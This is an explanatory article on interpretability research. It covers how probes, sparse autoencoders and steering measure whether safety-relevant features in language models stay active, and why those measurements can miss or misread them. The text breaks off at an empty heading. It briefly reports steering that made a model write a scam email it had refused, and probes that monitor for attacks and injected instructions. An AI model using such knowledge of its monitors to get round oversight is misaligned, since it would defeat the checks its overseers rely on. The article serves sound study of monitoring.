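# How persistently safety-relevant internal features stay active across unrelated inputs

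## What it means for a model's internal feature to be active

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers from the text it is given. Some patterns in those numbers correspond to things people can name, such as a city, a bug in a piece of code or a flattering tone. A property that the model represents in this way is called a feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports safety-relevant features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, including features for deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and the production of biological weapons, and others that seem to represent the model's own role as an AI assistant. A feature can be strongly present, or active, while the model processes one text and absent on the next. Anyone who hopes to monitor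 a model through its features, or to predict its behavior from them, needs to know whether the safety-relevant ones are active on nearly every text or only when the subject comes up.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters. The model outputs one token at a time, and each new token joins the input for the next prediction.

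Most current language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that what the model computes at a pronoun can draw on the noun a few words back. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. The usual picture of how the parts fit together comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. For every token the model maintains a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own result back:

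$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector as it enters layer $l$, and $F_l$ is everything the layer computes. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the vector for all later layers unless one of them deletes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this.

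An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, so a 1,000-token conversation in a 96-layer model yields about 96,000 activations. A claim that a feature "is active in this conversation" must therefore be about particular activations or an average of them.

### Directions and projections

Most work on features starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Superposition could allow a model to have more features than dimensions, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions.

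The projection of an activation onto a feature's direction measures how strongly that direction is present. It is the dot product of the activation with a vector of length one that points in the direction. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions and the feature's direction were (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 1) would have a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. The activation (−4, 3) is a longer vector, but its projection would be −2.4 + 2.4 = 0, so the feature would be absent from it.

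An activation's projection onto a feature's direction is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold above which the feature counts as active. Under superposition, a strongly active feature also produces a small projection on every direction that is not quite perpendicular to its own. A feature that looks weakly active on every input may therefore only reflect the activity of other features.

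### Pretraining, post-training and the chat format

Developers train a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to continue documents of every sort, including books, news articles, code and forum threads. This produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such documents well requires modeling the people in them. In their example, a base model has to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them believes and wants.

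Post-training turns this general predictor into an assistant. It may include further training on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026, *The Assistant Axis*). All of these methods push the model toward playing one character, the Assistant, who is helpful, honest and harmless.

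In both post-training and everyday use, the model receives a conversation as a transcript. One marker opens the human's turn, and another opens the Assistant's turn, where the model continues the text. When the person replies, the model receives the whole transcript again, with the reply and another pair of markers added. These markers are ordinary tokens that appear in every conversation, whatever its topic, and seldom in other text, so a feature that responds to them will be active in every conversation too.

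### The tools: probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A linear probe uses a model's activations to compute a score for one property, which the researcher chooses in advance. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They run labeled prompts through the model, collect the activations $x_j$ at a middle layer, and fit a vector $w$ that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A new prompt of $n$ tokens gets the score $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w^\top x_j$, the average dot product over its tokens, and is flagged if the score is above a chosen threshold. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations, and Google now runs them in its Gemini products to catch attempts at cyberattacks. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler method that requires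 no fitting. It takes the average activation on texts that look like tests, subtracts the average on texts that look like real use, and uses the difference as the direction. It also compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, which is a sensible check because a probe can pick up on any difference between the two sets of texts. Even a good probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

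A sparse autoencoder converts one activation into a list of strengths, nearly all zero, from which it can approximately rebuild that activation. Each strength belongs to one entry in a large dictionary, learned through training that rewards accurate rebuilding with few active (nonzero) entries. People or other models then label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it most. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. They call the entries features, while others use the more cautious word "latents" because an entry may not match anything the model uses. The dictionaries also have gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them, so the lack of a latent for a concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't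 represent it.

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation from itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe it as approximating the MLP with "a wider, sparsely-activating MLP layer". Because it imitates a step of computation, researchers can use it to trace how one feature contributes to another. In a cross-layer transcoder, features at one layer can also help predict the MLP outputs of later layers. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), this avoids rediscovering the same feature separately at every layer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace chains of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a method known as circuit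 tracing. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a direction $v$ and a strength $\lambda$, replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \lambda v$ while the model runs, and observes how its output changes. The added vector affects every later layer because, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains, the residual stream carries forward whatever anyone adds to it. Templeton and colleagues used a variant in which they held one latent at a fixed value. When they held a latent for scam emails at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. Steering gives evidence about cause, which a probe score or a list of active latents cannot give alone. But ten times the observed maximum is far outside the range that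 ordinary text produces, so a result like this shows more about what a direction can do when strongly amplified than about what it does on ordinary text.

### Always-on, dialogue-wide and triggered features

Some features, called always-on features, are active on nearly all inputs, regardless of format or content. Features that track position in the text are one example. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. They suggest that such latents stay active because position always matters for predicting the next token. For example, a model must track how long a sentence has run to put the period in the right place. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, a much lower threshold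 than always-on.

A dialogue-wide feature is active in nearly all conversations between a human and the Assistant but rarely in other text. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represents dialogue and the notion of an assistant. In ordinary documents, it is active on text such as interview transcripts, with a speaker's name before each line. It is also active, especially reliably, on prompts in the chat format, although the sparse autoencoder's training data contained no such prompts. Lindsey and colleagues tested a different feature on 100 short questions and statements, using a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The feature was active on all 100 when they were in the chat format and on one when they were not.

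Triggered features are active only in response to particular content or situations. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is active on pictures of the bridge and on mentions of it in many languages. It is weakly active on some other San Francisco landmarks and mostly inactive otherwise.

Which pattern a feature appears to follow depends on the texts it is tested on. Researchers who test only conversations cannot tell an always-on feature from a dialogue-wide one, because both will be active every time. If all the conversations were about sightseeing in San Francisco, the bridge latent might look like either. The count of 100 against one is informative because the test included questions without the chat format.

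### Persistence across inputs and across tokens

All three patterns describe what happens from one input to the next. How long a feature stays active within a single text is a separate question, because a feature can be active in many texts but only briefly in each.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for the planned rhyme word can become active on the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" on that token, and steering them changed the line's final word only when applied there. Similarly, a feature could be active in every conversation, but only on the marker that opens the Assistant's turn. Such a feature would persist across all inputs despite being active on very few tokens in each.

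Sun and colleagues found latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that stay active over long stretches of a text but seem to stand for something different in each text. One such latent tracked facts about a casino in one passage and healthcare in another. To test this, they steered the model with such latents and asked another language model whether the output fitted the text that had activated them. The judge found the match unclear in about 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts. Such a latent has a high activation rate even though no single concept stays active.

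In long conversations, a feature's activity can also be measured per turn, a scale between the single token and the whole input. Lu and colleagues average the projection onto a direction over each of the model's turns, which lets them see it weaken gradually during a conversation.

### When do safety-relevant features activate?

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024 and which appeared on arXiv in May 2026, gave the question its usual form. Templeton and colleagues did not find it surprising that features for deception or power-seeking exist. Pretraining text is full of betrayals, yes-men and killer robots, and representing these things helps a model predict that text. Models also show the corresponding behaviors, especially when users get around their safety training. Templeton and colleagues wrote that a "more interesting question" is "when do these features activate?"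 They wanted to know which features are active on the tokens that signify Claude's own identity, which are active during attempts to get around its safeguards, and which must be active or inactive before it will give advice on weapons of mass destruction.

They also warned against inferring too much from the answers. Knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and one feature could be involved in any of them. In their experiments, asking Claude about itself activated a feature for AI that escapes human control and threatens humanity. They noted that this need not indicate a malicious goal, since a model might use the same feature to explain that its training was meant to make it harmless.

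Constant activity makes this problem especially acute, and it can be interpreted in two ways. One is that it predicts robust alignment. If a feature tied to honesty or to refusing harm is active whatever the subject, it might keep shaping behavior on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, where a feature that needs a trigger could fail to activate. Lu and colleagues' findings give this interpretation some initial plausibility. They found that steering models toward the Assistant made them more helpful and harmless, and that drift away from it predicted harmful or bizarre behavior.

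The other reading is self-modeling, in which the constantly active feature is part of the model's representation of what it is and how it tends to behave. Marks and colleagues argue that a model represents the Assistant much as it represents characters in a story, and the chat format would activate that representation in every conversation. An honesty feature that is always active would then mean that the model represents the Assistant as honest, whether or not its answers are true.

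## How persistence is measured and what can hide it

Both interpretations of constant activity depend on evidence that the activity is constant, which is hard to establish. Every common measure of persistence depends on a threshold, the choice of texts, or both. The two most popular ways of finding features, contrasting two sets of texts and training a sparse autoencoder, also tend to discard whatever stays the same.

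### Measures of persistence

Take a feature with direction $d$, and let $p_t = d^\top x_t$ be its projection at token $t$. The feature's firing frequency is the share of $N$ sampled tokens on which the projection exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_t > \theta]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The 10% cutoff for dense latents applies to firing frequency, calculated with the latent's own activation strength in place of the projection. Sun and colleagues computed this frequency for some of their autoencoders over 100 million tokens of C4, a large collection of web pages. A latent that passes the cutoff on C4 could fire more or less often in conversations.

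The mean and variance of the projection need no threshold:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t-\mu)^2$$

An always-on feature should have a mean well above zero and a comparatively small variance, while a triggered feature should have a mean near zero and a large variance, since it is inactive on most tokens and very strong on a few. Sun and colleagues used projections to look for features that track position, because they suspected that the direction carries the position even on tokens where the latent is below its threshold. A nonzero mean projection is not enough to show that the model uses a direction. If the average activation over all text is not zero, every direction that isn't perpendicular to that average has a nonzero mean projection. A mean of 1.0 is therefore hard to interpret without the means for a few hundred random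 directions to compare it with.

It is also possible to count texts instead of tokens. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, treat a latent as active in a sequence if it fires at least once there. Over $M$ texts, the share in which a feature is active is

$$C(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{t \in m} p_t > \theta\Big]$$

The share of texts in which a latent fires at least once is usually much higher than $F$, the share of tokens on which it fires. If a latent fires on one token in 1,000, independently of what came before, it will fire at least once in about 10% of 100-token texts, 63% of 1,000-token texts and 99% of 5,000-token texts. Real latents tend to fire in clusters, which lowers these figures, but a claim that a feature is "active in nearly every conversation" may still mostly reflect how long the conversations were.

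For a probe, the corresponding measure is the false-positive rate, the share of $K$ unrelated texts whose score $s_k$ exceeds the threshold:

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[s_k > \theta]$$

A low detection rate on unrelated inputs is consistent with a feature that activates only in response to specific triggers. A high rate could mean that the feature is active on nearly all inputs, or that the probe is inaccurate.

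None of these measures shows how long a feature lasts after something has activated it. For that, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, compare the projection $\tau$ tokens after a latent fires with the projection at the moment of firing, subtracting the overall average from both:

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_{t+\tau} \mid \text{fires at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}{\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{fires at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}$$

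If the projection averages 1 overall, is 5 where the latent fires, and is 3 twenty tokens later, then $R(20) = 0.5$. In two small models, Luo and colleagues found that the projection stays elevated after a latent fires, and that it fades more slowly in natural documents than in sequences spliced from unrelated sentences. Firing frequency can therefore understate how long a direction remains present. But $R$ isn't useful for an always-on feature, because the projection is about the same where the latent fires as everywhere else, so the numerator and denominator both shrink toward zero.

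### How much the threshold and the text matter

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on activations from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to tell malicious prompts from benign ones, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. Raising the classification threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the false-positive rate from 6.8% to 3.7%.

The choice of text had a larger effect. Fomin tested each dataset with a probe trained on all the others. These probes wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, but 17.4% of a set of emails from the energy company Enron. The rate on Enron emails was under 1% when the training data included other Enron emails. Someone who tested only on Dolly would conclude that the feature rarely activates on unrelated text, and would miss the false positives on unfamiliar office email.

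Detection also depends on which token a probe reads. Fomin's main probes use the last token of the user's message. Reading four tokens later, at the end of the markers that open the Assistant's turn, lowered detection of one set of email attacks from 71% to 29% but raised detection of the harmful requests in another dataset, HarmBench, from 43% to 65%.

### Subtraction removes what both sets share

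Many of the directions in this field are differences of means, $v = \mu_A - \mu_B$, between two sets of texts. If both means contain a common part $c$, the subtraction removes it, since $(c + a) - (c + b) = a - b$. The method is meant to do this, because $c$ includes grammar, formatting and everything else the researcher wants to ignore. But it also removes any safety-relevant feature that is equally active in both sets.

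This example uses a hypothetical model and invented numbers. The model has an identity direction, which represents being the Assistant, and a refusal direction perpendicular to it. The table gives the mean projection onto each direction for three kinds of text, and the two differences a researcher might compute.

| Direction | Plain text | Harmless chat | Harmful chat | Harmful minus harmless chat | Harmless chat minus plain text |
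|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

Contrasting harmful with harmless chat gives a vector that is almost pure refusal. A researcher who uses only this contrast will conclude that the model's safety-relevant feature is a triggered one, and will miss the identity direction, which is 20 times as strong as the refusal direction on harmless chat. Contrasting harmless chat with plain text gives a vector that is almost pure identity, and the refusal direction disappears. Each contrast is accurate about the direction it finds, but that direction is not the only safety-relevant one.

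The identity direction also has a projection of 1.0 on plain text. All three sets share this component, so it appears in the raw means but in neither contrast. A trained probe has much the same limitation, since a component that is equal in both classes does not help separate them.

The same numbers show that a direction's category depends on the threshold and the sample. If every text is close to its set's average, the identity direction counts as always-on at a threshold of 0.5, dialogue-wide at 2, and never active at 5. The refusal direction's mean over a sample of chats is about 0.26 if 1% of them are harmful and 3.1 if half are, as might happen in a dataset built for safety testing.

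### What a sparse autoencoder puts in its bias

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not require anyone to choose two sets of texts, so they might seem to avoid the problem. In symbols, the latent strengths $f$ and the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ are

$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions in the dictionary. The function $\phi$ sets negative values to zero, and in newer designs small positive values too. The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a single vector that the SAE adds on every token. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity:

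$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$$

Here $S(f)$ is either the sum of the latents' strengths (an L1 penalty) or the number of active latents (an L0 penalty), and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

The penalty applies to $f$ but not to $b_{\text{dec}}$. Suppose the projection onto the identity direction were exactly 4.0 on every token in the training text. A latent could supply that component, but under an L0 penalty it would add $\lambda$ to the loss on each token, while the bias can supply it with no penalty. Training will therefore put the component in the bias, and the finished dictionary may contain no latent for it, however much the model relies on it. If the projection varies around 4.0, the bias can still supply the average, which leaves a mean squared error equal to the variance. A latent that is active on every token then reduces the total loss only if it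 removes more than $\lambda$ of that error, and even then it mainly tracks the fluctuations.

How much of a feature the bias absorbs depends on the training text. An SAE trained on a mixture of plain text and chat could put the shared 1.0 in its bias and use a latent for the extra 3.0, and that latent would then look dialogue-wide. An SAE trained only on chat could put nearly all of the 4.0 in its bias, and no latent would show the feature. Training text also affects what the latents represent. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that training on broad data fills a limited dictionary with frequent, generic patterns, and that restricting the data to medical text frees room for medical ones. A researcher can check for absorption by projecting $b_{\text{dec}}$ onto a candidate direction, but must first find that direction some other way.

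Features that vary too much for the bias to capture are still penalized. Under an L0 penalty, a latent active on every token adds 1,000 times as much to the loss as one active on every thousandth token. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes JumpReLU, a design in which each latent has its own learned threshold. Training raises that threshold until the reconstruction benefit of one more borderline activation equals $\lambda$, the penalty coefficient chosen by the researcher. Whether a latent counts as active on a weak signal therefore depends partly on $\lambda$, and the same feature can have different firing frequencies in two SAEs trained on the same model. The form of the penalty also matters. Dense latents were more common in JumpReLU SAEs than in an older design with an L1 penalty, though they still made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary with about 131,000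 entries. The choice of $\lambda$ also affects the average number of active latents, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE learns the wrong features when that number is wrong.

Some developers discourage frequent latents directly. Gemma Scope 2 is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, its training included a penalty that "prevented the formation of high-frequency features". Finding few always-on latents in those dictionaries is therefore no evidence that the models lack always-on features. A comment on the forum post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objects to this kind of penalty because frequent latents might be the axes of a subspace the model uses all the time. Splitting them into rarer latents could improve their interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features.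 The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives this objection some support. It reports that retraining an SAE from a different random starting point produced the same subspace of frequent latents but not the same individual latents. For such features, measuring the activity of the whole subspace is more reliable than measuring how often any one latent fires.

Absorption can also hide a general feature. When a general property nearly always accompanies a more specific one, an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by folding the general direction into the specific latent and leaving the general latent off. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post announcing a set of SAEs, warns that latents for frequent concepts "get shot to pieces" in this way because they co-occur with so much else. It expects better results from Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested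 inside larger ones so that the smaller ones have to learn general features. An identity feature would be especially prone to absorption. An ordinary SAE might represent it through one latent for an assistant discussing code, another for an assistant giving medical advice, and so on, all of which would look triggered rather than persistent.

### When the trigger is the dataset

A measurement can miss constant activity, and it can also make a feature look triggered by harm when the feature responds to something else. Researchers usually take harmful requests from one collection and harmless requests from another, and the two sets of requests differ in length, layout and tone as well as harmfulness.

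Fomin measured how easily those differences can be detected inside a model. A classifier using SAE latents from Llama-3.1-8B identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and one using raw activations reached 89.1%. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to classify the prompt correctly. The probes seem to have relied on this, since they performed worse on unfamiliar datasets. Their AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one, was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts and 0.912 when the whole test dataset was new to the probe.

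To find the latents responsible, Fomin retrained the SAE-based classifier once for each dataset, leaving that dataset out, and compared each latent's weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ without dataset $i$ to its weight $w_j$ in the full classifier:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A latent that detects attacks should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is missing, so its $r_j$ should be near 1. Fomin counted a latent as a shortcut if its $r_j$ was 0.5 or less. In Llama, 14 of the 50 latents with the largest weights (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% in Gemma 3 27B. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the Llama share from 14% to 56%.

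Six of the 14 shortcuts fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, yet one of those six kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. A higher firing rate on harmful prompts is therefore not enough to show that harmful content triggers a feature, although people cite it as evidence of this. The difference should also hold when the harmful and harmless texts each come from several sources, and preferably when they share a format and differ only in what they ask for.

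The confound can't simply be removed, because the signals for dataset and for maliciousness appear to partly overlap. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 0.02 points for random sets of 16 directions. The 14 shortcuts don't explain the drop in AUC, since removing them changed it by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause it.

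Bhalla and colleagues found a similar confound in Anthropic's data on which responses people judge less harmful. Latents for quotations and formal language were more active on the rejected responses because raters often had to choose between a harmful answer and a useless one, and the harmful answers were longer and quoted more sources. Someone who didn't know this could mistake the quotation latent for a harm feature.

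### Activity over time

Another limitation of standard SAEs is that they treat each token separately. Their training loss is a sum of per-token terms, and they encode each activation without reference to earlier ones. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the latents at one token are independent of those at every other token. Actual activations depend strongly on earlier ones. In two models, the activations at the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Standard SAEs are therefore poorly suited to finding what carries over from token to token, including any feature that stays active throughout a dialogue.

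Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that an attention layer can predict from earlier tokens and a part that is new:

$$x_t = x_{\text{pred},t} + x_{\text{new},t}$$

Only the new part has to be sparse. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow-changing half of Gemma 2 2B's activations, while standard SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37. Lubana and colleagues then applied both methods to 1,000 chat conversations and mapped the results in two dimensions. Only the predictable part cleanly separated the user's tokens from the Assistant's, although the training data had come from a base model with no chat training. The maps are qualitative evidence, but they suggest that information about who is speaking lies largely in the part of the activation that standard SAEs describe worst. However, the predictable part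 is dense, so it doesn't provide a short list of latents that someone could label.

Temporal SAEs, the method of Bhalla and colleagues, keep the list. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for high-level latents and add a loss term that rewards those latents for staying similar from one token to the next. With $z_t^{(i)}$ for the high-level latents at token $t$ of text $i$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ for cosine similarity, half of that term is

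$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

and the other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The numerator grows when neighboring tokens in the same text have similar latents, and the denominator grows when different texts do. The resulting latents follow the topic of a passage smoothly and change where the topic changes, though some keep firing into the next, unrelated passage. For always-on features the method is a poor choice. A latent with the same strength in every text increases the denominator as much as the numerator, and Bhalla and colleagues included the denominator partly to keep latents from becoming constant.

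Luo and colleagues let training decide how long each latent should last. In their Persistent SAEs, every latent has a running state $h_j$ that mixes its previous value with its current activation $a_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \kappa_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\kappa_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

A latent with a learned coefficient $\kappa_j$ of 0.9 loses half of its state after about 7 tokens, and one with 0.99 after about 69. Most latents were fast, and a small fraction were slow. In a safety test, Luo and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B read transcripts in which another model, working as an agent, came across text that sometimes contained a malicious instruction. Probes on fast latents and on standard SAEs detected the instruction well at the end of that text, but their accuracy fell toward chance over the next 350 tokens. Probes on the slowest 1% of latents kept a clearer signal. A standard SAE could therefore make the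 model's internal signal of a malicious instruction look brief when traces of it last much longer.

However, some of that persistence comes from the SAE, which carries the state forward by construction, so a slow latent can stay high after the model has dropped the information. Luo and colleagues think that both the carried state and renewed activation contribute. Their steering results are better evidence about the model. Pushing the model's activations along the slow latents' directions changed its answer to whether an injection had occurred more consistently than pushing along standard SAE directions. Persistent SAEs also keep the term $b_{\text{dec}}$, so a truly constant component can still end up there.

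All of these methods give a latent or direction one interpretation and apply it throughout a text, but that interpretation may not hold throughout. Sun and colleagues' latents, for example, tracked a casino in one passage and healthcare in another. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction separating true from false answers can reverse for the topic under discussion. A projection can therefore stay steady while its meaning changes. To rule that out, a researcher has to repeat the test that gave the direction its label, using examples with known answers, at several points in the conversation.

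## What sparse autoencoders find active most of the time

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually learn some dense latents, even though training discourages them. If a safety-relevant feature were always on, it might be among them. The dense latents researchers have interpreted so far mostly track grammar, position and other routine parts of predicting the next token. Comparisons of base and chat models have found latents for refusal and for questions about the model itself, but the ones described so far respond to particular content.

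### Where dense latents come from

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the most frequently active latents in several SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The top two were the same in every SAE. One was active on about 40% of tokens and grew stronger later in the text, and the other was active on about 35% and grew stronger toward the beginning. A third marked the first token but was active on about 30% of tokens, mostly at low values that looked like interference. A fourth, active on about 20%, responded most strongly to repetitive text such as series of dates. The ten most frequently active latents often included two that pointed in nearly opposite directions, which the paper tentatively attributes to a failure of optimization.

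At that time it was unclear whether dense latents reflected anything in the model. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and set that part of every activation to zero. Then they trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than the first, though it should have had about as many if training produced them from any data. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't get rid of dense latents, since their number leveled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

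The test shows that the activations contain something dense, but not that each dense latent is a single feature. Many sparse features that share a few directions could also keep a subspace active on most tokens, and Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are mixtures of this kind.

### Antipodal pairs

The opposite-pointing latents in GPT-2 turned out to be part of a general pattern. Sun and colleagues measured it with an antipodality score. If $e_i$ is the vector of encoder weights that latent $i$ uses to read the activation, and $d_i$ is its direction in the dictionary, the score is

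$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\big(\mathrm{sim}(e_i, e_j)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(d_i, d_j)\big)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity. If another latent has a similarity of −0.97 on both counts, the score is 0.94. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found no such duplicates. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend also held in GPT-2 and in SAEs of a different design.

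The likely reason is that a latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line, one for each direction.

Suppose one latent of a pair is active on 45% of tokens and its partner on a different 40%. The direction then carries a signal on 85% of tokens, although neither latent reaches half. Ranking latents individually by firing frequency would therefore underestimate how persistent the direction is.

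A pair may also encode deviations from an average that the SAE's bias already supplies. Sun and colleagues found a group of very frequent latents that line up with the bias vector, which fits this idea. An active latent in such a pair would mean that the model has more or less of something than usual, but wouldn't show whether the thing was present at all.

### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automated test for each.

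| Class | What the latents track | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" and "in" | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | The main topics of the current passage | When steering changes the topic, it goes the intended way more than 75% of the time |
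| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the next-token prediction is | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the ten directions that affect token scores least |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or most suppressed start with the same character |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

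The classes appear at different depths. Part-of-speech latents are most common in the first few layers, and latents for position within a sentence or paragraph mostly appear before layer 10. The paragraph latents seem to follow real paragraphs, since adding line breaks to a text did not activate them. Context-binding latents are in the middle layers, and alphabet latents become dense only at the end of the model.

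In its last step, the model multiplies its final vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Nullspace latents lie mostly along directions in that vector that hardly affect any score directly. But the model rescales the vector by its length before multiplying, so a large component in one of those directions shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less confident. When Sun and colleagues deleted one pair of nullspace latents, the model's uncertainty fell, and the effect was much smaller when they froze the rescaling. Nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25, and alphabet latents another 20%.

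The principal-component latents have no clear interpretation. More than half of all the dense latents are unexplained.

### Constant firing without constant meaning

Context-binding latents, such as the one that tracked a casino in one passage and healthcare in another, are the biggest problem with inferring a persistent feature from a high firing frequency. Activity often switches from one latent in a pair to the other when the topic changes.

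In their steering test, Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B at least 400 tokens of a document and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had been active. The model then wrote three continuations, one without steering and one steered toward each latent at twice the strength it had in that document. Another language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

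For one pair of latents in layer 12, when steering changed the verdict, it did so in the intended direction 76.5% of the time. In one document, the first latent was active on descriptions of a game and the second on the teams and the score. In another, the first was active on text about sunrise times and the second on years and locations. The share of unclear verdicts rose from 5.1% with phrases from the same document to 71.7% with phrases from other documents.

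Part of that rise is unsurprising, because a continuation will resemble phrases from its own document more than phrases from an unrelated one, whatever the latent means. The correct changes of verdict are harder to explain this way, since both sets of phrases came from the same document. Sun and colleagues say they can't rule out a single abstract property that people find hard to name. Either way, a label based on a few passages is unreliable. If a latent happened to be active on the fraud in three news stories, someone might call it a deception latent and then conclude from how often it fires that the model represents deception 40% of the time.

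### What the absence of safety latents shows

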